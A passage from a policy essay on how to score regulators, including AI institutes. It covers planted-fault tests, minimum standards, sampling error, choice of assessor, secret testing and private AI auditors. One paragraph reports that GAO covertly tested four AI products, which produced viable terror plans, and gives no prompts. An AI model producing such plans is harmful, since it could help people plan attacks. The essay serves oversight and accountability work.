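| Measure and definition | Source and frequency | Likely manipulation | Safeguard |
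|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time: share decided within the limit, with the median and the slowest tenth | Case records; quarterly | Staff rush before the limit, or stop the clock with trivial questions | Test for bunching, and publish total waiting time |
| Faults found: share of altered files in which reviewers spot the fault | Outside body that alters old applications; yearly | Managers warn reviewers | Mix the files with real applications |
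| Sound files refused: share of unaltered files that reviewers turn down | Same exercise; yearly | Reviewers pass anything doubtful | Publish next to faults found |
| Refusals reversed: share of refused products approved within two years without important new evidence | Case files; yearly | Staff refuse again to avoid a reversal | Outside experts review a sample of repeat refusals |
| Approvals later restricted: share of products that need a withdrawal, a narrower use or a stronger warning within three years | Hospital data and incident reports; yearly, by year of approval | The regulator avoids restricting anything | Outside experts decide which products needed it |
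| Missed findings: serious errors per 10,000 uses | Specialists who re-read a random sample; yearly | Firms give extra help to the sampled hospitals | Draw new hospitals every year |
| Time to act: days from a credible report of serious harm to a decision | Incident log; quarterly | Staff class reports as not credible | Outside experts recheck a sample of rejected reports |
| Patients kept waiting: expected patients per month × months past the limit, for products that win approval | Applications and case records; yearly | Firms exaggerate demand | Replace the forecast with actual use after a year |
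| Service: answers to factual questions from approved and refused firms, with fixed weights | Outside survey; yearly | The regulator picks friendly firms | An outside body draws the sample |

"Approvals later restricted" has a precedent at the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care providers in England. According to the National Audit Office, the commission has tracked the percentage of newly registered providers that it has to act against at their first inspection. This is a good measure because registering bad providers raises it. But the commission also carries out the inspections, so it could lower the figure by inspecting less carefully. Asking outside experts which products needed a restriction avoids this problem.

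"Patients kept waiting" measures delay by the number of patients it affects. If a tool would help 20,000 patients a month and the decision comes two months late, the regulator has kept 40,000 patients waiting. A late decision on a tool for 50 patients a month adds far less to the total, although an on-time percentage would count both decisions the same. The measure fails the refuse-all check because a product that never wins approval adds nothing to the total, so "sound files refused" and "refusals reversed" are needed to detect a regulator that refuses everything.

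The scorecard should count a major update as a new product. Otherwise, a firm could win approval for a cautious first version and make the risky changes later, and the regulator's record would show only the sound decision to approve the first version.

Four measures are suitable as minimum standards in the first year. The regulator should decide at least 85% of cases on time, find at least 60% of planted faults, refuse no more than 10% of files that are sound, and approve no more than 10% of products that later need restricting. The restriction measure can only be provisional until three years have passed. Service has no minimum, but the assessor should publish the service score because confusing letters waste time.

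### Two regulators on a weighted average

Suppose regulators A and B do similar work, and an assessor has these results for them.

| | Decided on time | Satisfaction, of 5 | Planted faults found | Approvals later restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | 98% | 4.3 | 9 of 20 | 6 of 50 |
| Regulator B | 88% | 3.6 | 16 of 20 | 2 of 50 |

To combine the columns, the assessor converts each to a score out of 100. Satisfaction becomes 86 for A and 72 for B, the planted faults become 45 and 80, and the share of approvals that needed no restriction becomes 88 and 96. If speed and satisfaction each carry 40% of the weight and the other two carry 10% each, the totals are

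A: 0.4 × 98 + 0.4 × 86 + 0.1 × 45 + 0.1 × 88 = 86.9

B: 0.4 × 88 + 0.4 × 72 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.1 × 96 = 81.6

A wins by a wide margin, even though it missed more than half of the planted faults. The weights are close to current practice. Five British regulators publish 139 indicators, of which 108 measure speed, opinion or awareness, so a plain average of all 139 would give those subjects 78% of the weight.

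Changing the weights can reverse the result. If w is the combined weight of speed and satisfaction, and each pair of measures splits its share equally, A's lead is 33.5w − 21.5 points. A comes first if w is above about 64%, and B does if it is lower.

Equal weights, which seem neutral, put B ahead by 84.0 to 79.3, but they create a different problem, which appears when the assessor adds two imaginary regulators to the comparison. One approves everything, scores 4.5 for satisfaction and later has to restrict 10 of its 50 approvals. The other refuses everything and scores 1 for satisfaction, the lowest possible.

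| | Mostly speed and satisfaction | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | 86.9 | 79.3 |
| Regulator B | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| Approves everything | 84.0 | 67.5 |
| Refuses everything | 68.0 | 80.0 |

The regulator that approves everything beats B with the first set of weights, and the one that refuses everything beats A with equal weights. The second result also depends on a scaling choice that few readers would check. Dividing satisfaction by 5 gives even the worst rating 20 points. If a rating of 1 counted as zero, A would beat the regulator that refuses everything by 78 to 75.

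Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) face the same choice in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, where they score countries' AI policies on paper. They weight their categories equally by default but keep the differences between categories visible. Assessors should do at least that, because with only a single total, a regulator can offset missed faults by answering letters quickly, which doesn't protect patients from those faults.

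### The same regulators on minimum standards

Minimum standards rule out that bargain, because a good result on one measure can't make up for a failure on another. But the four results above are not enough, because the regulator that refuses everything would pass every minimum they can test. It decides on time, finds all 20 faults and has no approvals to restrict.

B may also be refusing good applications. If approved firms rate both regulators 4.5 and refused firms rate both 2.5, the satisfaction scores imply that A refuses 10% of applications and B refuses 45%. B may just receive worse applications, so the assessor checks by mixing 40 fault-free files in with those containing planted faults. Suppose A refuses one of the 40 and B refuses three.

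| Minimum standard | A | B | Approves everything | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 85% decided on time | 98% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 12 of 20 planted faults found | 9, **fails** | 16 | 0, **fails** | 20 |
| No more than 5 of 50 approvals later restricted | 6, **fails** | 2 | 10, **fails** | No approvals |
| No more than 4 of 40 sound files refused | 1 | 3 | 0 | 40, **fails** |

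Only B passes. The scorecard still lists A's speed and popularity, but they can't offset the faults A missed.

Minimum standards still depend on judgement. If the deadline standard were 90% instead of 85%, B would fail too, and a minister who liked A could raise the standard after seeing the figures. Fixing the standards in advance prevents this. A pass also doesn't show how far above the minimum a regulator is, so the assessor should publish the results as well as the verdicts. If only the verdicts were published, a regulator that had found 12 faults would have no reason to look for more.

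### How far the samples support the verdict

The samples are small, so this verdict is much less certain than the table suggests. B found 35 percentage points more of the planted faults than A, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 58 points. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this wide would still appear about 5 times in 100. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

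If both regulators reviewed the same 20 faults, the assessor can use the paired comparison from banking. If B found all nine faults that A found and seven more, the probability of a split this uneven by chance is 0.016. If A found four faults that B missed and B found 11 that A missed, the probability is 0.12.

The evidence on restrictions is weaker still. If the two regulators were equally careful, a gap as large as 6 restrictions in 50 approvals against 2 in 50 would appear about 27% of the time. The assessor would need about 180 approvals from each regulator to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between restriction rates of 12% and 4%.

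Comparing one regulator with a fixed standard is no easier. A regulator whose true detection rate is 60% will find fewer than 12 of 20 faults, and so fail by chance, in about 40% of tests. One whose true rate is 45% will pass about 13% of the time. A's true rate might still meet the standard, since a regulator with a 60% rate would find nine or fewer faults about 13% of the time. A failed on restrictions by a single product.

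A fair assessor would therefore report A as below the standard but unconfirmed, and schedule more tests. If A then found 27 of 60 faults, its detection rate would still be 45%, but the plausible range would narrow to about 32–58%, and the assessor could call it a failure with some confidence. The on-time percentage can be reported without this caution because it usually covers every decision, but its precision makes the least informative column look the most reliable.

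More tests cost money, and 60 test files a year, 20 faulty and 40 sound, would more than double the work of a regulator that decides only 50 real cases. The regulator could spread the tests over three years or give reviewers only the relevant part of each file. Reviewers who receive part of a file will know it is a test, so the results will show what they can find when they try rather than what they usually find in routine work. For a very small regulator, that may be the best evidence available.

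### Box-ticking and expert judgement

Many people who have worked in a public body will object that scorecards encourage box-ticking, and there is evidence for this. The Pensions Regulator in Britain once set a target for pension trustees to pass 13,000 modules of its online training course. They passed 17,385, after new modules brought many former users back, and the regulator marked the result green, according to the National Audit Office. These passes don't show that anyone ran a pension scheme better. The regulator later began to list outcomes separately from its own performance, which was an improvement.

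Good guidance doesn't end the habit either. More than two years after publishing theirs, the auditors reported on how the British regulators of water, energy, communications and financial services measured how well consumers were protected. All four were taking steps to improve but had "further to go to do so in a meaningful way" (quoted in Loveday, 2019, *Regulators can't prove they give value for money says spending watchdog*).

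Box-ticking is easiest when staff can score well without doing the job, as they can when a measure counts meetings or guidance notes. It is much harder to fake finding a planted fault while passing the sound files next to it, unless staff have learned the answers. The box-ticking objection is therefore strongest against measures such as "test plan completed", which staff can satisfy by running tests badly, and weakest against planted faults. It is also a good reason to keep scorecards short. In Australia, ministers already issue statements of expectations on efficiency and the burden of regulation, and regulators often report against them in their annual reports, according to ANZSOG. A ministry that adopts a new scorecard should drop an old measure for each one it adds.

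A more serious objection is that a few experienced people would learn more from a month inside the regulator than from any table. They would notice if the reviewers were afraid of their director, or if the most talented tester was about to leave. They could also recognise an institute's best work, which may be discovering a danger that nobody had thought to plant as a test.

Both scorecards do rely on experts to grade severity, review files and decide which products needed restricting. But experts are most useful when someone checks their judgements. A few simple figures from banks' accounts predicted failures four or five years ahead better than American examiners did, and the Federal Reserve's Washington staff had thought well of the office that supervised Silicon Valley Bank. The people who made these judgements were experienced and had far more access than an outside panel would get.

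A panel should be able to disagree with the scorecard in writing. If it thinks A missed nine of its 11 faults because the assessor planted them unrealistically, it should say so, name the files and predict how A will do on a more realistic set. The next round of tests will show whether the panel was right. After several rounds, the assessor will know how much weight to give the panel's objections.

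## Who should measure, and what the scores should affect

Both scorecards leave the hardest jobs to outside assessors, who plant the faults, draw the samples and judge the files. An assessor who wants more approvals can undermine a sound scorecard without changing its definitions, by planting easy faults or setting the minimum just below last year's result. An assessor who wants to look tough can plant faults that nobody could find.

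### Five kinds of assessor

| Assessor | Access to evidence | Independence from industry | Independence from government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsoring ministry | Good, but mostly through what the regulator sends | Weak if the ministry also promotes the industry | None |
| Audit office | Strong powers over public bodies, few over firms | Strong | Strong, as it reports to the legislature |
| Inspector general | The best: works inside the agency and can interview its staff | Strong | Partial, as the government can dismiss the office-holder |
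| Legislature | Can call witnesses and often demand documents, but has few specialists | Mixed, as members care about local employers | Depends on who holds the majority |
| Foreign peers | What the host shows them, usually for a week or two | Strong, though they may share the profession's assumptions | Good, unless they need the host's invitation |

British ministers now review their main regulators twice a year, and the UK government reports that the first round is complete. HM Treasury's *Prudential Regulation Authority* (2025), the minutes of one review, records that the minister discussed the bank supervisor's performance against its legal objectives and "in relation to the government's economic policy". The Financial Conduct Authority's first review covered the same two subjects, according to HM Treasury's *Financial Conduct Authority* (2025). At the bank supervisor's next review, a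 new minister thanked its chief executive for helping to launch a report on mutuals (customer-owned firms) and passed on the positive feedback she had received, according to HM Treasury's *Prudential Regulation Authority* (2026).

Publishing these minutes is useful, and a ministry can act on a bad result faster than any other assessor. But a minister who has asked a regulator to take more risk will be slow to mark it down when a risk goes wrong. Ministries are also lax about assessing themselves. The business department, which runs the regulator dashboard, promised to finish its overdue reviews of its own rules by July 2025 but still had five outstanding in May 2026, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post implementation reviews* (2026).

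The British government has also commissioned independent experts to review regulators, starting with the Office of Rail and Road. Their task, according to the UK government's *Regulator Performance Independent Review Programme*, is to tackle "challenges and barriers that prevent growth". Even an independent expert with that remit may look only for ways a regulator is too strict, and not for ways it is too lenient.

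Audit offices have less reason to favour either error. The National Audit Office found that ministers had never defined how much risk they wanted regulators to take. It also counted the current plan as the tenth attempt in 20 years to cut the cost of regulation, a number that ministers launching a plan would not have volunteered. But British law bars the auditors from questioning the merits of a policy, so they can't object to the level of risk that ministers eventually choose.

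An inspector general can examine individual decisions more closely. In 2009 the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported on the commission's failure to catch Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. Over 16 years the commission had received six substantive complaints about Madoff and carried out three examinations and two investigations, none done competently. Staff never confirmed with an outside party that Madoff's trades had taken place. If the commission had been scored on throughput, these would have counted as five completed cases.

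Inspectors general are vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. An assessor whose job depends on the government's goodwill may go easy on an agency the government likes.

Legislatures have the best claim to decide how bad a wrongful approval is compared with a wrongful refusal, because voters can remove their members. They are less suited to measuring either kind of error. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a House of Lords committee complained that neither Parliament nor the government could properly measure how well Britain's financial regulators support long-term growth. The complaint was fair, but it was about growth. Legislators tend to ask about safety only after a disaster.

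### What foreign reviewers have found

Foreign peers know the technical work and have no budget or constituency in the host country, but three long-running schemes show that this expertise and independence aren't always enough.

The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of foreign regulators to countries that invite them. In 2007 a team reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The reviewers judged the regulator independent in practice and suggested that the law make this clearer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a commission of the Japanese parliament concluded that the regulator had colluded with the company that ran the plant. The reviewers had compared Japan's institutions with international standards, and such a visit reveals little about how officials behave when a company objects. Reviewers did more good in 2016, when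 they told Japan's new regulator that its inspection rules were too rigid, and Japan changed the law the next year.

The International Monetary Fund assesses countries' financial systems and bank supervision. In 2006 it judged the outlook for Ireland's financial system positive. Two years later the Irish state had to guarantee the debts of the country's main banks. Like the American examiners who missed early signs of failure, the reviewers had trusted banks too much because they looked healthy during a boom.

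The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation agency, has had a clearer success. It requires every member country to undergo audits and publishes serious concerns. In 2015 it warned of major weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and Thailand replaced its regulator and recertified its international airlines. The organisation withdrew its warning in 2017.

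The aviation audits had more effect because other countries acted on them. Thai airlines lost business until their regulator improved, which gave the industry a financial reason to support stricter oversight. AI has no equivalent yet. The national AI institutes have run tests together, but they don't audit one another, and they would need a common standard before they could. They could start by exchanging test models with planted faults, with the British institute preparing models for the Singaporean one and vice versa.

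No single assessor in the table has enough access, skill and independence. An audit office is the best choice to run the scorecard, and it should contract technical specialists to plant the faults. The legislature should set the relative weight of the two errors, and an inspector general should investigate complaints. The ministry should receive the results at the same time as everyone else and be accountable for what it does about them.

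### Assessing secret work

Some of an AI institute's work has to stay secret, such as the questions in its hacking tests. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) goes further and sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

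The same official therefore helps to set the standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this and proposes a second opinion from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. These centres would be independent of the industry but less independent of the government, since they work under contract to the defence department, which also oversees the NSA.

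Auditors with security clearance are a better check on the government. They read everything and publish a conclusion without the dangerous detail. GAO showed how this can work when it covertly tested four AI products in 2026 and published its findings without the prompts or the name of the model behind each result, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports. GAO might find it harder to audit the NSA. A 2011 directive tells intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO but lets them withhold information about their core intelligence work, and the NSA could argue that its AI tests are part of that work.

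Closed reports to legislators fill part of that gap. Members of an intelligence committee can read the full results and question the officials responsible. But they can't easily show the report to an outside expert, and voters have to trust their account of it. The committee should agree with the agency on a few figures to publish every time, such as the share of planted faults found. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee prints asterisks where it has removed text, so readers at least know something is missing.

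Publishing material after a delay also lets outsiders check it. The Federal Reserve releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years, and its officials know historians will read them. AI tests go out of date much faster, so an institute could publish most of them after a year or two, or once it stops using them.

An institute can also prove later that it didn't alter its criteria. On the day it adopts them, it publishes a hash of the file containing them, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing one word of the file changes the code, but nobody can recover the file from the code. When the institute publishes the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches. The institute should add random text to the file before calculating the hash, so that outsiders can't find the criteria by testing guesses.

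### When the criteria are secret too

The American framework for voluntary testing, which the government has never published, lacks even these safeguards. In October 2026 officials answered a lawsuit by withholding all 30 records they had found, including the seven-page framework, on grounds such as national security and commercial confidentiality. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) notes that the government's letter doesn't reveal what the framework requires, who takes part or which models it covers. Without the criteria, outsiders can't check:

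- whether the threshold is strict enough to catch a dangerous model;
- whether officials applied the same threshold to every developer;
- whether they changed it after seeing a result;
- whether anyone tested for the danger that later appeared.

Publishing a pass rate would not solve this, because outsiders still couldn't tell whether the test was demanding or easy. Also, no one can run the approve-all check on a measure they haven't seen.

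Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the government's critics. Allen (2026), writing for the non-profit that brought the lawsuit, argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials are now choosing which companies can release their products. The executive order contradicts this by expressly ruling out any mandatory licence, but officials could put pressure on a company without requiring a licence, and outsiders cannot confirm that the framework follows the order. Outsiders can still test the released models themselves, as GAO did, and compare the results with any assurance the government has given.

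### Publication, management action and money

A score can affect a regulator in three ways. The assessor can publish it, managers can use it to change how staff work, or the government can tie pay or budgets to it.

Scores should be published by default, but publishing them can do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding very ill patients, whose health suffered as a result. An AI institute could also protect its record by declining to test difficult models, so the assessor should report how hard the institute's cases were.

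Managers are well placed to act on most of the measures, because the right response to a poor score depends on its cause. If reviewers miss faults in data from older scanners, they need training or a better checklist. A manager can arrange either within weeks, and staff have little reason to hide a weakness if admitting it brings help.

Tying scores to pay is more dangerous. The US Department of Veterans Affairs once aimed to see patients within 14 days, and the target counted towards senior managers' bonuses. Staff falsified records and kept unofficial waiting lists, which came to light in 2014. In an internal audit, 13% of the scheduling staff interviewed said someone had told them to enter a different date from the one the patient had asked for. This kind of cheating was likely because the people under pressure recorded the data themselves and many clinics had too few doctors to meet the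 target honestly.

Strong pressure doesn't always corrupt a measure. In the early 2000s, English hospital managers could lose their jobs over long waiting lists, while Scottish managers faced much less pressure. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) found that waits fell in England compared with Scotland, with no sign that patients' health suffered. But patients wanted shorter waits in themselves, whereas a fast decision from a regulator is worth little if it is wrong.

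A government should therefore pay for a result only if outsiders collect the data, staff can achieve the result honestly, and they can't improve it by making something unmeasured worse. There must also be enough cases, because with only 20 planted faults, luck often decides whether a regulator meets the minimum, and a bonus for meeting it would partly reward luck. The bonus would also give a manager who expected to fall one short a strong incentive to obtain a leaked test case.

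Before changing a failing regulator's budget, the government should find out why it failed. Cutting the budget would leave the public with an even weaker regulator, and raising it automatically would reward failure. If reviewers lacked time, the government can pay for more of them, but if they had time and ignored the evidence, it should replace the managers. Firms' fees can fund the work, as they do at the FDA, as long as the firms have no say in how much a particular regulator receives.

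### Staff surveys and whistleblowers

Records that managers control can hide the gaming that a score encourages, so the assessor needs a way to hear from staff directly. In the veterans' case, a doctor who had worked at the Phoenix hospital exposed the secret lists and could explain in detail what happened there. Interviews with schedulers at hundreds of hospitals then showed how far the practice had spread.

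An assessor should run the staff survey whenever it collects the scores, and look for conflicts between the two. If an office's decisions speed up while more of its reviewers report pressure to sign, the assessor should re-examine some of the office's files before praising it. A poor survey result should trigger this kind of check but never affect pay. If it did, managers would soon tell staff how to answer.

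Whistleblowers need somewhere to report outside their own chain of command, as the inspectors at Southwest Airlines did. The assessor can track whether whistleblowers lose their duties, move office or leave within a year more often than similar colleagues. The number of disclosures is a bad target because it would fall if managers frightened people into silence.

This protection matters more when the work is secret, because staff who test classified models can't lawfully take their concerns to a newspaper. American intelligence staff can take an urgent concern to Congress through an inspector general, so dismissing inspectors general weakens that route to Congress as well as the office.

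### Private auditors for AI companies

Governments short of specialists may turn to private assessors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

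The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The companies also set these standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak standard. None of the published commitments provides for inspecting the auditors.

Financial auditing shows why someone should check the work of AI auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board publishes the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. That share was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. These rates probably overstate the problem in a typical audit, since the board picks many audits that look risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean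 that the company's accounts were wrong. But financial auditing is an established profession with detailed standards, and AI auditing is not.

KPMG, which had been doing badly in the board's inspections, hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. Anyone who plants faults to test AI auditors should expect similar attempts to learn about the tests in advance.

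The deeper problem is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. They expect auditors chosen by the audited company to be lenient so that they are chosen again, and auditors appointed by a public body to compete on quality. Their description is idealised, and they did not measure how well each system works.

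In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that put about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under new rules. The regulator assigned each auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit, and their factories polluted less.

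The bonus made auditors more honest because it depended on a second team's measurements rather than on the factory's opinion or the auditor's own records. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show exactly how much each one helped.

A rough calculation suggests that assigning auditors matters more than threatening them. Suppose an AI company pays its auditor $5 million a year and would normally keep the same one for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor

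0.3 × 5 × $5 million = $7.5 million

Suppose the government rechecks one report in ten, and a recheck exposes a lenient report 70% of the time. A lenient auditor then has a 7% chance of exposure, so the penalty must exceed $7.5 million / 0.07, or about $107 million, for honesty to be more profitable than leniency. Rechecking half of all reports lowers that threshold to about $21 million. If the government assigns the auditor, the company can't take the contract away, and the $7.5 million cost disappears.

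### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any private regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes.

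Private regulators could pay specialists more than a government can, and would have a reason to find cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety. But developers could also choose a regulator for its leniency, as Countrywide did when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by judging private regulators on outcomes. Where serious events are rare, though, a lenient regulator could keep its licence for years before the government could detect the problem from outcomes, so the government would have to judge it on precursors and planted faults instead.

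The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, takes up part of the idea. It would license independent organisations to verify whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill and point out that the public learned of recent hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. By comparison, they say, Boeing would not be left to decide alone whether a faulty aircraft could fly. Boeing is a poor example, because its own employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX. A licence would have to prevent verifiers from depending on the companies they check, including through consulting work for them.

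Stein and colleagues sensibly suggest that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, while private firms audit management and security under public oversight. They roughly estimate that this could require hundreds of public staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union.

The six American companies could agree, without waiting for a law and before they sign contracts, to let a public body pick each auditor from an approved list. Each auditor would serve a fixed term and do no other work for the company. The companies could also pay into a common fund and let government testers repeat a random sample of the auditors' checks. This would give the government a deficiency rate for AI auditors after the first year.
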